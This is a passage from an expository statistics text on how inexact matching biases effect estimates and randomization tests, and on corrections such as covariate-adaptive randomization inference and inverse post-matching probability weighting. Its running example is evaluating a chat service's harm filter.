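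Suppose conversation A has a propensity score of 0.6 and conversation B has one of 0.3. The chance that only A is filtered is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the chance that only B is filtered is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If exactly one is filtered, the probability that it is A is therefore p = 0.42/0.54 = 7/9. Suppose also that A ends in harm and B does not, whether or not either is filtered. The observed difference, filtered minus unfiltered, is +1 with probability 7/9 and −1 with probability 2/9. Its expected value is 5/9, although the filter has no effect on either conversation.

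Larger sets have the same problem. *Rebar* (2015), a paper on combining matching with predictions from many covariates, gives a general formula for the bias when the target is the effect on the treated. For a set of n units with one treated member, it reduces to

[n/(n − 1)] Σ (pᵢ − 1/n) Yᵢ(0),

where pᵢ is the chance that unit i was the treated one. Only the untreated outcomes appear, because the analyst already sees what happened to the treated unit under treatment. If A shares a set with four conversations like B, its chance of being the filtered one is 7/15 rather than 1/5, and the expected estimate is 1/3 instead of zero.

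### A useless filter in 10,000 pairs

In a hypothetical study of 10,000 matched pairs, the filter has no effect. In 9,500 of the pairs, both conversations are low-risk, each with a 2% chance of ending in harm. In the other 500, the algorithm found no close match, so it paired a high-risk conversation (propensity 0.6, harm rate 20%) with a low-risk one (propensity 0.3, harm rate 2%).

In each mismatched pair, the expected difference is (7/9 − ½) × 2 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.10. These make up 5% of all pairs, so the filter appears to raise the overall rate of harm by 0.5 percentage points.

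On average, 389 of the 10,000 filtered conversations are high-risk, compared with 111 of the unfiltered ones. The match still passes the usual balance check, because the standardized difference on the high-risk flag is about 0.18 and the limit is 0.2. But the standard error of the estimate is only about 0.22 points, so the bias from this imbalance is about 2.3 standard errors. As a result, the useless filter appears significantly harmful in a nominal 5% test about 63% of the time.

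A longer log makes this worse. If the share of mismatched pairs stays at 5%, the bias stays at 0.5 points while the standard error shrinks:

| Pairs | Standard error (points) | Bias in standard errors | False rejections at nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.7 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 2.3 | about 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 7.2 | nearly 100% |

The stricter limit of 0.1 would have rejected this match, but a match that passes it can still distort the test in a larger log. If 1.5% of pairs are mismatched, the standardized difference is just under 0.1 and the bias is 0.15 points, which is 0.7 standard errors with 10,000 pairs and 2.3 with 100,000. The standardized difference does not depend on sample size, so no fixed limit on it can protect the test for every log length.

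### When the close partners run out

The table holds the share of mismatched pairs constant as the log grows. *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* (Sävje, 2019) shows that when each untreated unit can be matched only once, a longer log often does not supply close enough partners to eliminate the mismatches.

Suppose 10% of all units belong to some category and three quarters of those are treated. The category's untreated units run out once a third of its treated units have been matched. At any sample size, the remaining treated units, 5% of the whole sample, have to be matched to units from other categories.

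The service from the first section has the same shortage, with 1,600 filtered high-risk conversations and only 400 unfiltered ones. Suppose the analyst keeps all 2,000 filtered conversations by matching 1,200 of the high-risk ones to low-risk unfiltered conversations. The harm rate among the unfiltered matches is then (400 × 20% + 1,600 × 1%)/2,000 = 4.8%, compared with 6.5% among the filtered conversations. The filter appears to raise the harm rate by 1.7 percentage points, when it actually lowers the rate for these conversations by 9.7 points. A log a hundred times as long would narrow the confidence interval but leave the bias unchanged.

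The shortage also reaches units whose own propensity is below one half. When the highest-scoring treated units run out of partners, they take untreated units from just below them, and the treated units there must look lower still. Sävje defines p* as the lowest score such that at least half of the units at or above it are treated. In large samples, the bias in the estimated effect on the treated approaches

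[P(e ≥ p*) / 2P(Z = 1)] × {E[Y(0) | Z = 1, e ≥ p*] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0, e ≥ p*]}.

The first factor is the share of treated units with scores of at least p*. The second is the gap in untreated outcomes between the treated and untreated units in that range.

For example, suppose the propensity scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. Only 40% of units are treated, so untreated units outnumber treated ones overall. But the average score between 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5, so p* is 0.2, and about 94% of the treated units have scores above it. If the rate of harm without the filter is a quarter of the propensity score, the bias approaches 2.8 percentage points.

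This bias disappears only if no unit has a score above one half, or if the treated and untreated units above p* would have had the same average outcome without treatment. Sävje proves a similar result for other matching distances, so changing the metric does not remove the bias. The variance may still fall to zero, in which case the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

Full matching and reusing untreated units both avoid the shortage. In one-to-one matching, an analyst can check for the problem directly by estimating how many units have scores of one half or more. The running example would fail any balance check because the standardized difference on the high-risk flag is 1.5.

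### What happens to the reshuffling test

In *On the statistical role of inexact matching in observational studies*, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2022) worked out how often Fisher's test rejects a true sharp null as the sample grows, when every confounder is recorded and the pairs are chosen to minimise the total Mahalanobis distance.

In the first example, a single covariate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and both the propensity score and the average outcome are linear in it. If any units have propensities above one half, the probability of a false rejection tends to 1, whatever the nominal level. The second example has two covariates, and 35% of units are treated, so there are nearly twice as many untreated units as treated ones. Some propensities still exceed one half, and the probability of a false rejection again tends to 1. The same is true under propensity score matching, nearest-neighbour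 matching or any other method that pairs as many units as possible.

Adjusting the test statistic by regression, as an analyst would after a trial with some chance imbalance, can fail to fix the problem even if the regression model is exactly right, as the third example shows. The adjusted estimate is then unbiased, but the reshuffling test understates how much it varies and so rejects too often. In the real matched data, the treated units still have higher covariate values than the untreated ones, which makes it hard for the regression to separate the effect of treatment from that of the covariate, so the estimate is noisy. Reshuffling breaks the link between treatment and covariate, so the reshuffled estimates vary less than the real one.

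Guo and Rothenhäusler studied only the sharp null and constant effects, but the failures they found also apply to tests of the weak null, because the sharp null implies the weak null.

The pairing also depends on who got the filter. Pimentel and Huang (2023), in *Covariate-adaptive randomization inference in matched designs*, describe a treated unit with a high propensity that has to be paired with an untreated unit with a much lower one. If the first unit had been untreated instead, the algorithm could have paired it with another treated unit with a similarly high propensity, and the original pair would not have formed. Swapping the treatment labels within the pair then produces an assignment that could not have led to this match. The formula for the bias in one pair doesn't account for this because it holds the pairs fixed. Pimentel and Huang mostly hold them fixed too, and they cite a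 suggestion by Pashley and colleagues that matching may still work well in practice.

### Slow improvement with four covariates

If every propensity is below one half, the analyst can match each treated unit more and more closely as the sample grows, and the bias goes to zero. But the standard error also goes to zero, in proportion to 1/√n. Guo and Rothenhäusler prove that, in this setting, the reshuffling test of the difference in means is valid in large samples if and only if the bias shrinks faster than 1/√n.

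Their fourth example is a simulation with four covariates, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Only the first affects the propensity or the outcome. It raises the propensity, which never exceeds 0.475, and raises the outcome by 3 per unit, with noise of variance 1. They drew 2,000 samples at each sample size, from 200 to 2,000 units. The bias shrank roughly in proportion to n^(−0.45), slightly slower than the required n^(−0.5), and the false rejection rate of the nominal 5% test appeared to rise with sample size.

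The example is favourable to matching in most respects. The outcome is a linear function of one covariate, all relevant variables are recorded, and there are enough untreated units across the full range of covariate values. But the algorithm has no information about which covariate matters, so it mostly reduces differences in the other three.

### Why three covariates can be safe

Jin (2026), in *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?*, gives conditions under which the leftover differences are harmless because the bias they cause shrinks faster than 1/√n. The result applies when there are at most three covariates and the analyst pairs each treated unit with a different untreated one, choosing the pairs that minimise the total squared distance. It also assumes that the covariates are continuous with no empty regions in their range, that the average untreated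 outcome is a smooth function of them, and that the propensity score varies smoothly and stays below one half by a fixed margin.

The plain reshuffling test of the difference in means is therefore valid in large samples, both for the sharp null and for the hypothesis that the average effect on the treated is zero. It requires neither an outcome model nor an estimate of the propensity score. Guo and Rothenhäusler had proved a version of this result for the sharp null with one covariate, and conjectured that it would hold for up to three.

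The limit of three comes from how quickly the covariate differences within pairs shrink as the sample grows. If n conversations are spread evenly through a unit cube with one dimension for each of d continuous covariates, each conversation has about 1/n of the volume to itself, so its nearest neighbour is about n^(−1/d) away. With 10,000 conversations, that distance is about 0.0001 for one covariate and 0.1 for four.

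If every gap pointed the same way, with the filtered conversation always the riskier of the two, the bias would be about as large as r and would shrink faster than 1/√n only with a single covariate. Earlier theory often bounded the bias this way, by adding up the sizes of the gaps and ignoring their signs.

Most of the gaps cancel. Viel, Truquet and Yamane (2025) explain why in *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching*, for matching that reuses untreated units. At a given distance r, the nearest untreated unit is almost equally likely to lie in any direction. It is slightly more likely to lie where untreated units are denser, but over a short distance r the density changes only in proportion to r. The average signed gap is therefore on the order of r², or n^(−2/d). The curvature of the outcome function adds an error of the same order.

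The cancellation fails at the edge of the covariates' range. For example, a prompt with a risk score near the maximum has neighbours on only one side. But if the region the covariates cover has a reasonably regular shape, only a share of about r of all units lies that close to the edge, so together they also contribute about r × r. Viel and colleagues give the geometric conditions under which this holds.

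The bias, n^(−2/d), shrinks faster than 1/√n when d is below four, at the same rate when d is four, and more slowly when d is above four. With six covariates, for example, the ratio of the bias to the standard error grows in proportion to n^(1/6).

One-to-one matching without reuse is harder to analyse because each pairing changes which partners are left for the other units. Jin adds t times the imbalance, for small t, to the total distance that the algorithm minimises. The derivative of the minimum with respect to t, at t = 0, equals the imbalance in the original match. Replacing one unit in the data barely changes the minimum, and Jin uses this to show that the imbalance is of order n^(−2/d) here too, up to logarithmic factors.

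In Jin's simulations, the propensity ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, the treatment helped some units and hurt others, and its average effect on the treated was zero. A nominal 5% test rejected this true hypothesis at the following rates over 2,000 runs:

| Covariates | n = 500 | n = 2,000 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
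| 6 | 14.5% | 21.5% | 28.7% |

With four covariates, the error rate is too high but stable across sample sizes, as the theory predicts for a bias that shrinks at the same rate as the standard error. With six, the error rate doubles as the sample grows from 500 to 5,000 units. Greedy matching gives similar results.

Jin also proves that the test can fail with four covariates, using an example where the treatment changes no outcome. Untreated units are scarce in a narrow band of the covariate space, so treated units there are often matched to untreated units outside it. The outcome function bends downwards across the band, so matches on either side have lower values on average, and the gaps do not cancel. The propensity never exceeds 1/17 in this example, so there are at least 16 untreated units for every treated one throughout the space.

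### How far the three-covariate result reaches

The limit applies only to covariates that the analyst matches inexactly. A discrete covariate, such as the user's product, does not count if it is identical within every pair. But a risk score, the date and the age of the account already make three inexactly matched covariates.

The theorem also concerns random samples from a population and the average effect on the treated in that population, whereas the tests of the previous section hold one log fixed. Jin notes that fixing the covariates would make the analysis even harder. The theorem also requires squared distances, and it is not known whether it holds for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance that Guo and Rothenhäusler used.

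A better pairing rule is unlikely to raise the limit much. *The Limits of Experimental Design* (2026) proves a related result for experiments in which the researcher forms pairs and then randomizes treatment within them. Because of the randomization, poor matches add variance rather than bias. In the worst case, no pairing rule eliminates this extra variance, even if the number of units grows exponentially with the number of covariates. The paper attributes the persistent bias of matching in observational studies to the same geometry.

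A very large pool of untreated units can help in principle. Guo and Rothenhäusler mention theories that assume far more than N₁^(d/2) untreated units, where N₁ is the number of treated units and d is the number of covariates. With five covariates, 100 filtered conversations would require far more than 100,000 unfiltered ones, which a busy service might have, but 10,000 filtered conversations would require far more than 10 billion.

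The extra units also have to resemble the treated ones. Sävje gives the example of a new medical treatment that only some hospitals offer. Researchers can easily find more untreated patients, but these come from the other hospitals. In the hospitals that offer the treatment, a substantial share of patients still get it. Likewise, a chat service that mostly filters high-risk prompts can add millions of unfiltered conversations to its log without adding many high-risk ones.

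Matching on the propensity score alone would reduce the number of covariates to one. This works well if the analyst knows the true score and it is always below one half. But two conversations with the same estimated score may have different true scores. Sävje notes that estimating the score consistently generally requires further assumptions, so the analyst has to model the score correctly instead of finding close matches on many covariates.

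### Balance tests and calipers as a defence

Many analysts would reply that they test for balance before they look at outcomes. Pimentel and Huang trace a careful version of this defence to Hansen (2009). On this view, certain balance tests check whether treatment was actually assigned as if by a fair lottery within matched sets, so an analyst whose match passes can ignore the remaining covariate differences.

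A balance test that compares the match with a paired experiment is worth running because it can detect imbalances that the rule of 0.2 misses. In the example of the useless filter, the match passes that rule, yet the high-risk conversation is the filtered one in 389 of the 500 mismatched pairs on average. If a fair coin decided which conversation in each pair was filtered, the expected number would be 250, and 389 is more than 12 standard deviations above that.

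The result of a balance check depends heavily, however, on what the differences are compared with. Guo and Rothenhäusler also applied Hotelling's T² test, which compares the means of all the covariates at once, to every run of their four-covariate simulation. It never detected imbalance, even at the lenient 10% level. Hotelling's test, like the ordinary t test, checks whether the groups differ by more than they would if treatment had been assigned to individuals completely at random. Such an assignment leaves chance differences of order 1/√n in the covariates. The reshuffling test for pairs is reliable only when the differences are smaller than that, because its standard error barely accounts for them.

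Their simulation can show how much an undetectable imbalance biases the inference. Suppose the treated and untreated groups differ on the first covariate by half as much as they typically would in a completely randomized experiment. The usual balance tests would not detect this difference. But the covariate strongly affects the outcome, so the difference shifts the estimate by 0.87 standard errors if the pairs otherwise match closely. This raises the false rejection rate of a nominal 5% test to about 14%.

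A balance test that uses a paired experiment as its standard is more sensitive. According to Guo and Rothenhäusler, it can detect cases where the false rejection rate tends to 1, but passing it does not guarantee that the rate is close to 5%. Balance tests compare only covariates, but the bias also depends on how strongly those covariates affect the outcome.

Pimentel and Huang also object that the theory behind the balance tests assumes the propensity gaps within sets shrink to zero as the sample grows. This requires ever more untreated units close to each treated one, which is unreasonable if analysts match within natural groups of limited size, such as patients in one hospital or students in one school. More data then adds more groups but doesn't make the matches within each group closer. An operator who compares conversations only with others by the same user has this problem, since adding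 users to the log does not give any one of them more conversations.

They also object that a failed balance test doesn't show the analyst what to do next. Analysts usually respond by tightening the caliper on the propensity score, but a standard caliper doesn't make treatment equally likely for both members of a pair. If the logits of the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations allows one member to have odds of treatment 1.22 times those of the other, so p can be as high as 0.55 rather than 0.5. To restore consistency when untreated units are scarce, the analyst has to narrow the caliper as the sample grows and reweight the remaining treated units to represent those the caliper excluded, as Sävje notes.

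The evidence from simulations on propensity calipers is mixed. Guo and Rothenhäusler cite simulations by Pimentel in which the calipers reduced the false rejection rate, and simulations by Schafer and Kang in which the estimate remained severely biased despite the calipers. They also cite theoretical work on calipers for the covariates themselves, suggesting that with a moderate number of covariates an analyst may have to discard the vast majority of treated units to get a valid test.

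In the useless-filter example, the scores of 0.6 and 0.3 are 1.25 apart on the logit scale, so a caliper of 0.2 would exclude all 500 mismatched pairs and remove the bias. Those pairs contain every high-risk conversation in the match, so if no closer partners are available, the operator can estimate the effect only for low-risk conversations.

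## Correcting the test of no effect on anyone

Covariate differences that remain after matching bias the usual test because it reshuffles which member of each pair was filtered as if both were equally likely, even where the real chances were 7/9 and 2/9. An analyst who can work out the real chances can reshuffle with those instead.

### The chance of having been the treated one

The post-matching probability is the chance that a given unit in a matched set was the treated one, given that the set contains exactly one treated unit. Bayes' rule gives it from the propensity scores. Take a set of n units with scores e₁ to eₙ, and assume that the service decided on each unit independently. The probability that unit i received the treatment and no other unit did is eᵢ times (1 − eⱼ) for every other unit j. The set can contain exactly one treated unit in n ways, so the analyst divides by the sum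 of all n such products:

pᵢ = eᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − eⱼ) / Σₖ eₖ ∏ⱼ≠ₖ (1 − eⱼ).

Dividing the top and bottom by the product of all n terms (1 − eⱼ) leaves

pᵢ = oᵢ / Σₖ oₖ, where oᵢ = eᵢ/(1 − eᵢ).

A unit's post-matching probability is therefore its odds of treatment divided by the sum of the odds in its set. Scores of 0.6 and 0.3 correspond to odds of 3/2 and 3/7, which sum to 27/14. Dividing each of the odds by that sum gives probabilities of 7/9 and 2/9, as before.

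A full match also contains sets with several filtered conversations and one unfiltered one. By the same argument, each conversation's chance of being the unfiltered one in such a set is proportional to 1/oᵢ.

The post-matching probabilities depend only on the ratios of the odds of filtering. In a logistic regression, the difference in log-odds between two units depends on their covariates but not on the model's constant term, so an error in the overall rate of filtering cancels out. If the log-odds of filtering rise by 5 as the risk score goes from 0 to 1, the pair of prompts with risk scores of 0.83 and 0.79 differ by 0.2 in log-odds, and the riskier prompt has a post-matching probability of 0.55.

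### Reshuffling with unequal chances

Pimentel and Huang call the resulting procedure covariate-adaptive randomization inference. It has five steps:

1. Estimate every unit's propensity score, for example with a logistic regression of the treatment on the covariates.
2. Convert the scores to odds and divide each by the sum of the odds in its matched set.
3. In each set, draw one unit as the treated one with these probabilities, independently of the other sets.
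4. Recompute the test statistic for this assignment, leaving the outcomes as they are.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of draws with a statistic at least as extreme as the real one.

If all units in a set have the same score, each has a probability of 1/n, and the procedure becomes the usual reshuffling test.

In the six invented pairs used earlier, every filtered conversation scored lower for harm than its partner. If a fair coin decided which conversation in each pair was filtered, the chance of an average difference that low is 1/64, or 0.016. But suppose the service filters more of the traffic from a product for schools, where prompts are mild, so that each filtered conversation had a post-matching probability of 0.6. The chance then rises to 0.6⁶, or 0.047, which is weaker evidence that the filter did anything.

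For pairs, the mean and variance of the corrected null distribution have short formulas. Let K be the number of pairs, Dₖ the difference in outcome between the first and second unit of pair k (in any fixed order), and Vₖ the difference between their post-matching probabilities. Then

mean = (1/K) Σ VₖDₖ and variance = (1/K²) Σ (1 − Vₖ²)Dₖ².

With fair coins, every Vₖ is zero, so the null distribution has mean zero and the same variance as in the usual test. In the useless-filter example, V is 5/9 in the 5% of pairs that are mismatched, and the high-risk conversation in those pairs is 18 percentage points more likely to end in harm. The null distribution is therefore centred, on average, at 0.05 × 5/9 × 18 = 0.5 points, which is equal to the bias that made the filter look harmful.

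*Permutation Tests for Matched Pairs with Adjustments for Covariates* (Rosenbaum, 1988) describes the forerunner of this test, a method that adjusts permutation tests for observed differences within pairs. Rosenbaum's earlier *Conditional Permutation Tests and the Propensity Score in Observational Studies* extended Fisher's test to non-randomized data. According to Pimentel and Huang, this earlier approach works very well, but only with one or two discrete covariates. They also cite a 2011 dissertation by Baiocchi, which briefly proposed probabilities proportional to the scores rather than to their odds. For scores of 0.6 and 0.3, this would give a probability of 2/3 instead of 7/9 and remove only part of the bias.

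The corrected test gives a confidence interval for an effect c that is the same for everyone, in the same way as the usual test does. With pairs, one batch of draws is enough to test every value of c. If a draw leaves a share s of the pairs unswitched and gives a difference in means of T when c is zero, the difference for any other c is T − c(2s − 1). For a point estimate, the analyst can take the c with the largest two-sided p-value or, more simply, subtract the mean of the corrected null distribution from the observed difference.

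### When the scores are estimates

The derivation assumes that the analyst knows the true scores. With estimated scores, the draws come from a slightly wrong distribution. Pimentel and Huang prove that if nothing relevant went unrecorded and the sharp null is true, a test at level α rejects with probability at most

α + d,

where d is the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of the treatment. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

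The bound can be very loose for a long log, because small errors add up over pairs. Suppose both members of each of 10,000 pairs were equally likely to get the filter, but the model gives the one with the longer prompt a probability of 0.51. The member with the longer prompt should then get the filter in about 5,000 pairs, but the model predicts 5,100, two standard deviations more. The distance d is about 0.68, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 73%, but the actual rate would stay near 5% if prompt length were unrelated to harm.

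Pimentel and Huang also give conditions under which d vanishes in large samples. The logistic model must be correct, and the analyst must fit it to a separate sample that grows faster than the matched one. With N units in the fitting sample, each matched unit adds an error of order 1/N to a bound on d², so the total for n matched units is of order n/N. Few matching studies set aside that much data, but they note that the approach is natural when covariates are much easier to collect than outcomes. A chat service may be in this position if it automatically logs which conversations the filter covered but needs people to grade the answers for harm.

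Their simulations gave similar results whether the scores came from a separate sample of 10,000 or from the data being analysed. But Heng and colleagues warn that treating estimated scores as known can make confidence intervals too narrow.

### How it compares with calipers and regression

Pimentel and Huang simulated data in which the treatment changed no outcome and about 30% of units received it. Only the first covariate affected both treatment and outcome. They compared fair-coin reshuffling with their own test, with a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the estimated scores, and with a regression-adjusted statistic from Rosenbaum's *Covariance Adjustment in Randomized Experiments and Observational Studies*. The regression adjustment replaces the outcomes with the residuals from regressing them on the covariates.

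In the hardest setting, with 1,000 units and ten covariates, nominal 5% tests rejected the true sharp null at these rates over 8,000 runs:

| Method | Analyst's models right | Analyst's models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 43.6% | 52.1% |
| Corrected chances, estimated scores | 13.3% | 23.4% |
| Corrected chances, true scores | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Fair coins with caliper | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Fair coins with regression adjustment | 4.3% | 6.8% |

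In the last column, the covariate's real influence on both treatment and outcome is cubic, while the analyst's regressions assume straight lines.

The correction removes most of the excess error, but a caliper and regression both remove more here. However, a caliper widens the interval because it drops treated units, and regression requires a model of the outcome, which may be hard to specify for something like harm in a chat. The correction does not drop treated units or require an outcome model, and it did not widen the interval in any setting where the error rate was under control.

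The error rates were much lower in small samples. With 100 units, two covariates and correct models, the error rate was 8.9% when assuming fair coins and 6.5% with the corrected test. The overall pattern was the same after Pimentel and Huang discarded every run in which any standardized difference exceeded 0.2, so the usual balance check would not have caught the problem.

An analyst who has the scores could also skip matching and reshuffle treatment across the whole dataset. But matching gives some protection when the model for the scores is badly wrong. In one simulation, treatment depended on whether two covariates had the same sign, which a logistic regression on each covariate cannot detect. Matching reduced the test's rejection rate from 13.5% to 7.2%, because close pairs mostly had the same combination of signs and so the same true score.

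### Welders and heart catheters

Pimentel and Huang also reanalysed two medical datasets. The first measures DNA-protein cross-links, a form of genetic damage, in 21 welders and in men with other jobs. Following Rosenbaum, they matched each welder to one of only 26 controls on age, race and smoking. The welders were on average 1.5 years younger than their matched controls, but the welder had the higher estimated propensity in 15 of the 21 pairs and the lower in four. The one-sided p-value was 0.015 with fair coins and 0.029 with corrected chances. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, only the fair-coin result would have been significant.

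The second dataset records right-heart catheterization, a procedure for monitoring critically ill patients, and deaths within thirty days. The first of two matches used a tight caliper, which kept the scores in each of 1,538 pairs within 0.03 of each other. With this match, the correction changed the estimated increase in mortality only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.3 percentage points.

The second match had 1,507 pairs and no caliper. It balanced the groups by taking equal numbers of treated and untreated patients from each twentieth of the score distribution. The standardized difference in the score between the groups was 0.033, but scores within a pair differed by 0.166 on average and by as much as 0.672. The correction lowered the estimate from 6.8 to 6.2 points and changed the 95% interval from 3.8–9.8 to 3.4–8.9. The corrected interval is narrower because the factor 1 − V² reduces the variance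 from uneven pairs.

Both intervals exclude zero, so the correction did not change the conclusion about catheterization. An analyst can also combine the corrected chances with Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis for unrecorded confounders.

### The match depends on who was treated

In the table of simulations, the corrected test rejected 14% of the time even with the true scores and the right models. This happened because, as noted earlier, some reshuffled assignments could not have led to the actual match. Pimentel and Huang call this problem Z-dependence, after the symbol Z for treatment. The test should draw only from assignments that could have led to the actual match.

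Four conversations are enough to show this. Suppose their propensity scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the service filtered the first two. An algorithm that minimises the total squared difference in scores pairs 0.6 with 0.4 and 0.5 with 0.3. Swapping labels within these pairs gives four assignments:

| Filtered | Best match for that assignment | Chance if the pairs are fixed | Chance given the actual match |
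|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 (real) | 0.6 with 0.4, 0.5 with 0.3 | 48% | 84% |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.5 with 0.6, 0.4 with 0.3 | 22% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.6 with 0.5, 0.3 with 0.4 | 21% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.4 with 0.6, 0.3 with 0.5 | 9% | 16% |

If the service had switched the filter in only one pair, the algorithm would have chosen other, closer matches, so only the first and last assignments lead to the actual match. If the filter does nothing and harm rises with the score, the real assignment gives the largest possible difference. The one-sided p-value for that difference is 0.25 with fair coins, 0.48 with corrected chances and 0.84 once the analyst also excludes the two impossible assignments.

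*Re-evaluating the impact of hormone replacement therapy on heart disease* (Pimentel and Yu, 2024) gives an example with four treated and six untreated units. Only three of the 16 assignments preserve the match, and the three p-values are 0.0625, 0.11 and 0.41.

The effect of Z-dependence varies widely between simulations. Pimentel and Huang isolated it by holding the pairs fixed and redrawing which unit in each pair was treated, using the true probabilities. With 1,000 units, ten covariates, correct models and the true scores, this reduced the corrected test's error rate from 14.0% to 5.0%. With 100 units and two covariates, the rate fell only from 6.8% to 5.4%. But when they made the outcome depend ten times as strongly on the covariate, the error rate with 100 units and estimated scores was 28.4% with ordinary matching and 4.5% with fixed pairs. Reshuffling without matching avoids Z-dependence,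 but in that last setting it made the average confidence interval about two and a half times as long.

For very small samples, a computer can rerun the match for every assignment. Pimentel and Huang did this with 30 units in ten pairs. In one dataset, only 300 of the 1,024 assignments preserved the match. Across 2,000 datasets, excluding assignments that changed the match lowered the error rate from 31.1% to 4.2%.

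Pimentel and Yu developed a faster algorithm for larger samples. It looks for pairs whose scores overlap, as in the four-conversation example, and switches either all of them or none. It also checks whether an unmatched control would have been a closer match. They applied it to 53,045 women in an observational study of hormone therapy, in which the rate of coronary heart disease was 0.64 percentage points lower among treated women than among their matches. The one-sided p-value was below 0.001 with fair coins, 0.002 with corrected chances and 0.035 with the new method. The algorithm requires pairs matched on a single score, so it does not cover full matching or matching on the Mahalanobis distance.

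In a deployment log, the service decides which conversations to filter before anyone forms pairs. This makes it hard to defend the view of some statisticians that matching is a way of preparing the data, and that independent assignment is as reasonable to assume within pairs as among the original units. The problem can still be negligible in favourable cases, because Jin's theorem for up to three covariates allows the pairs to depend on the treatments.

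### Why it does not reach the average effect

The corrected test still tests the sharp null. It computes the centre of its null distribution from the observed outcomes, assuming they would have been the same under any assignment. If the filter helps some conversations and harms others, that centre can be wrong, even if the scores are correct and the pairs are fixed.

Take a pair in which A had probability p of being the filtered conversation. After the analyst subtracts the null mean, the pair contributes 2(1 − p)[Y_A(1) − Y_B(0)] if A got the filter and 2p[Y_B(1) − Y_A(0)] if B did. The expected contribution is

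4p(1 − p) × (average effect in the pair).

The factor is 1 when p is 1/2 and 0.69 when p is 7/9, so pairs with uneven odds get less weight. This weighting doesn't matter if the filter has no effect on anyone, because every pair then contributes zero. But if the filter does have effects and they average to zero across the pairs, the weighted average may not be zero.

Suppose instead that the filter in the 10,000-pair example cuts the rate of harm from 20% to 0.5% in the 500 high-risk conversations and raises it from 2% to 2.5% in the 19,500 low-risk ones. The average effect is zero. But all the benefit falls in the mismatched pairs, which get less weight, so the corrected difference is centred at about +0.15 percentage points. A nominal 5% test then rejects the true weak null about 10% of the time, or about 60% with 100,000 pairs. Studentizing would not fix this, because the error is in the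 centre of the distribution rather than its spread.

Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, prove that when fair coins assign treatment within pairs and outcomes are 0/1, the ordinary reshuffling test is valid for the weak null at any sample size. Their proof requires every assignment to be as likely as the one with all the labels swapped, which is not true when the chances are 7/9 and 2/9. They also show that doubling the one-sided p-value gives a valid test for some designs with unequal group sizes, but only if all units are interchangeable, which inexactly matched units are not.

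Pimentel and Huang expect the corrected test to work almost unchanged for the bounded null hypothesis that the filter made no conversation worse. For the average effect, the analyst needs a statistic that gives every pair its full weight, which can be obtained by dividing each outcome by the unit's post-matching probability of receiving the treatment it received.

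## Correcting the estimate of the average effect

Zhu and colleagues proposed dividing outcomes by their post-matching probabilities, a method they call inverse post-matching probability weighting (IPPW). A conversation that received the filter despite a low probability of receiving it therefore counts for more. The extra weight makes up for the likelier assignments, in which the conversation would not have received the filter and its outcome with the filter would not have been observed.

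Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that unit j in set i received the treatment, given how many of the set's nᵢ units did. The estimate for the set is

λ̂ᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ [ZᵢⱼYᵢⱼ/pᵢⱼ − (1 − Zᵢⱼ)Yᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)],

and the overall estimate weights each set by its share of all N units:

λ̂ = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N) λ̂ᵢ.

If the match is exact and mᵢ units in the set received the treatment, then every pᵢⱼ equals mᵢ/nᵢ and λ̂ᵢ is the ordinary difference in means.

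The estimator is unbiased because the potential outcomes are fixed and Zᵢⱼ equals 1 with probability pᵢⱼ:

E[ZᵢⱼYᵢⱼ/pᵢⱼ] = pᵢⱼYᵢⱼ(1)/pᵢⱼ = Yᵢⱼ(1),

E[(1 − Zᵢⱼ)Yᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = (1 − pᵢⱼ)Yᵢⱼ(0)/(1 − pᵢⱼ) = Yᵢⱼ(0).

Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over all units gives λ, the sample average treatment effect. The proof doesn't require a model of the outcomes or any assumption about how effects vary. In the earlier example where the filter's benefits and harms cancelled, the corrected difference was centred at +0.15 percentage points, while the IPPW estimate is centred at zero, the true average.

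### One pair, then 10,000

In a pair, the formula reduces to the ordinary difference (filtered minus unfiltered) divided by twice the probability of the assignment that happened. Take the earlier pair in which A had a 7/9 chance of being the filtered conversation. A ends in harm and B does not, whatever the filter does. If A got the filter, the ordinary difference is +1 and the IPPW estimate is 9/14. If B got it, the ordinary difference is −1 and the IPPW estimate is −9/4. The expected value is

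7/9 × 9/14 − 2/9 × 9/4 = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0,

which is correct for a filter that does nothing. The ordinary difference had an expected value of 5/9.

The correction raises the variance for this pair from about 0.69 to 1.45, mostly because of the large negative estimate in the less likely case. For a single pair, this makes the estimate worse, since the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, rises from 1 to 1.45. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the variance but does not remove the bias of the ordinary difference.

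In the study of 10,000 pairs with a useless filter, the ordinary estimate had a bias of 0.5 percentage points and a standard error of 0.218 points. With the right probabilities, IPPW removes the bias and has a standard error of 0.229 points. The standard error rises by only about 5% because 95% of the pairs have even odds, and the weights leave those pairs unchanged. A nominal 5% test then rejects the true effect about 5% of the time instead of 63%, and its rejection rate stays at about 5% with 100,000 pairs. With fewer than about 200 pairs, though, the uncorrected estimate has the smaller mean squared error, because the variance added by weighting exceeds the squared bias.

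### A quirk of larger sets

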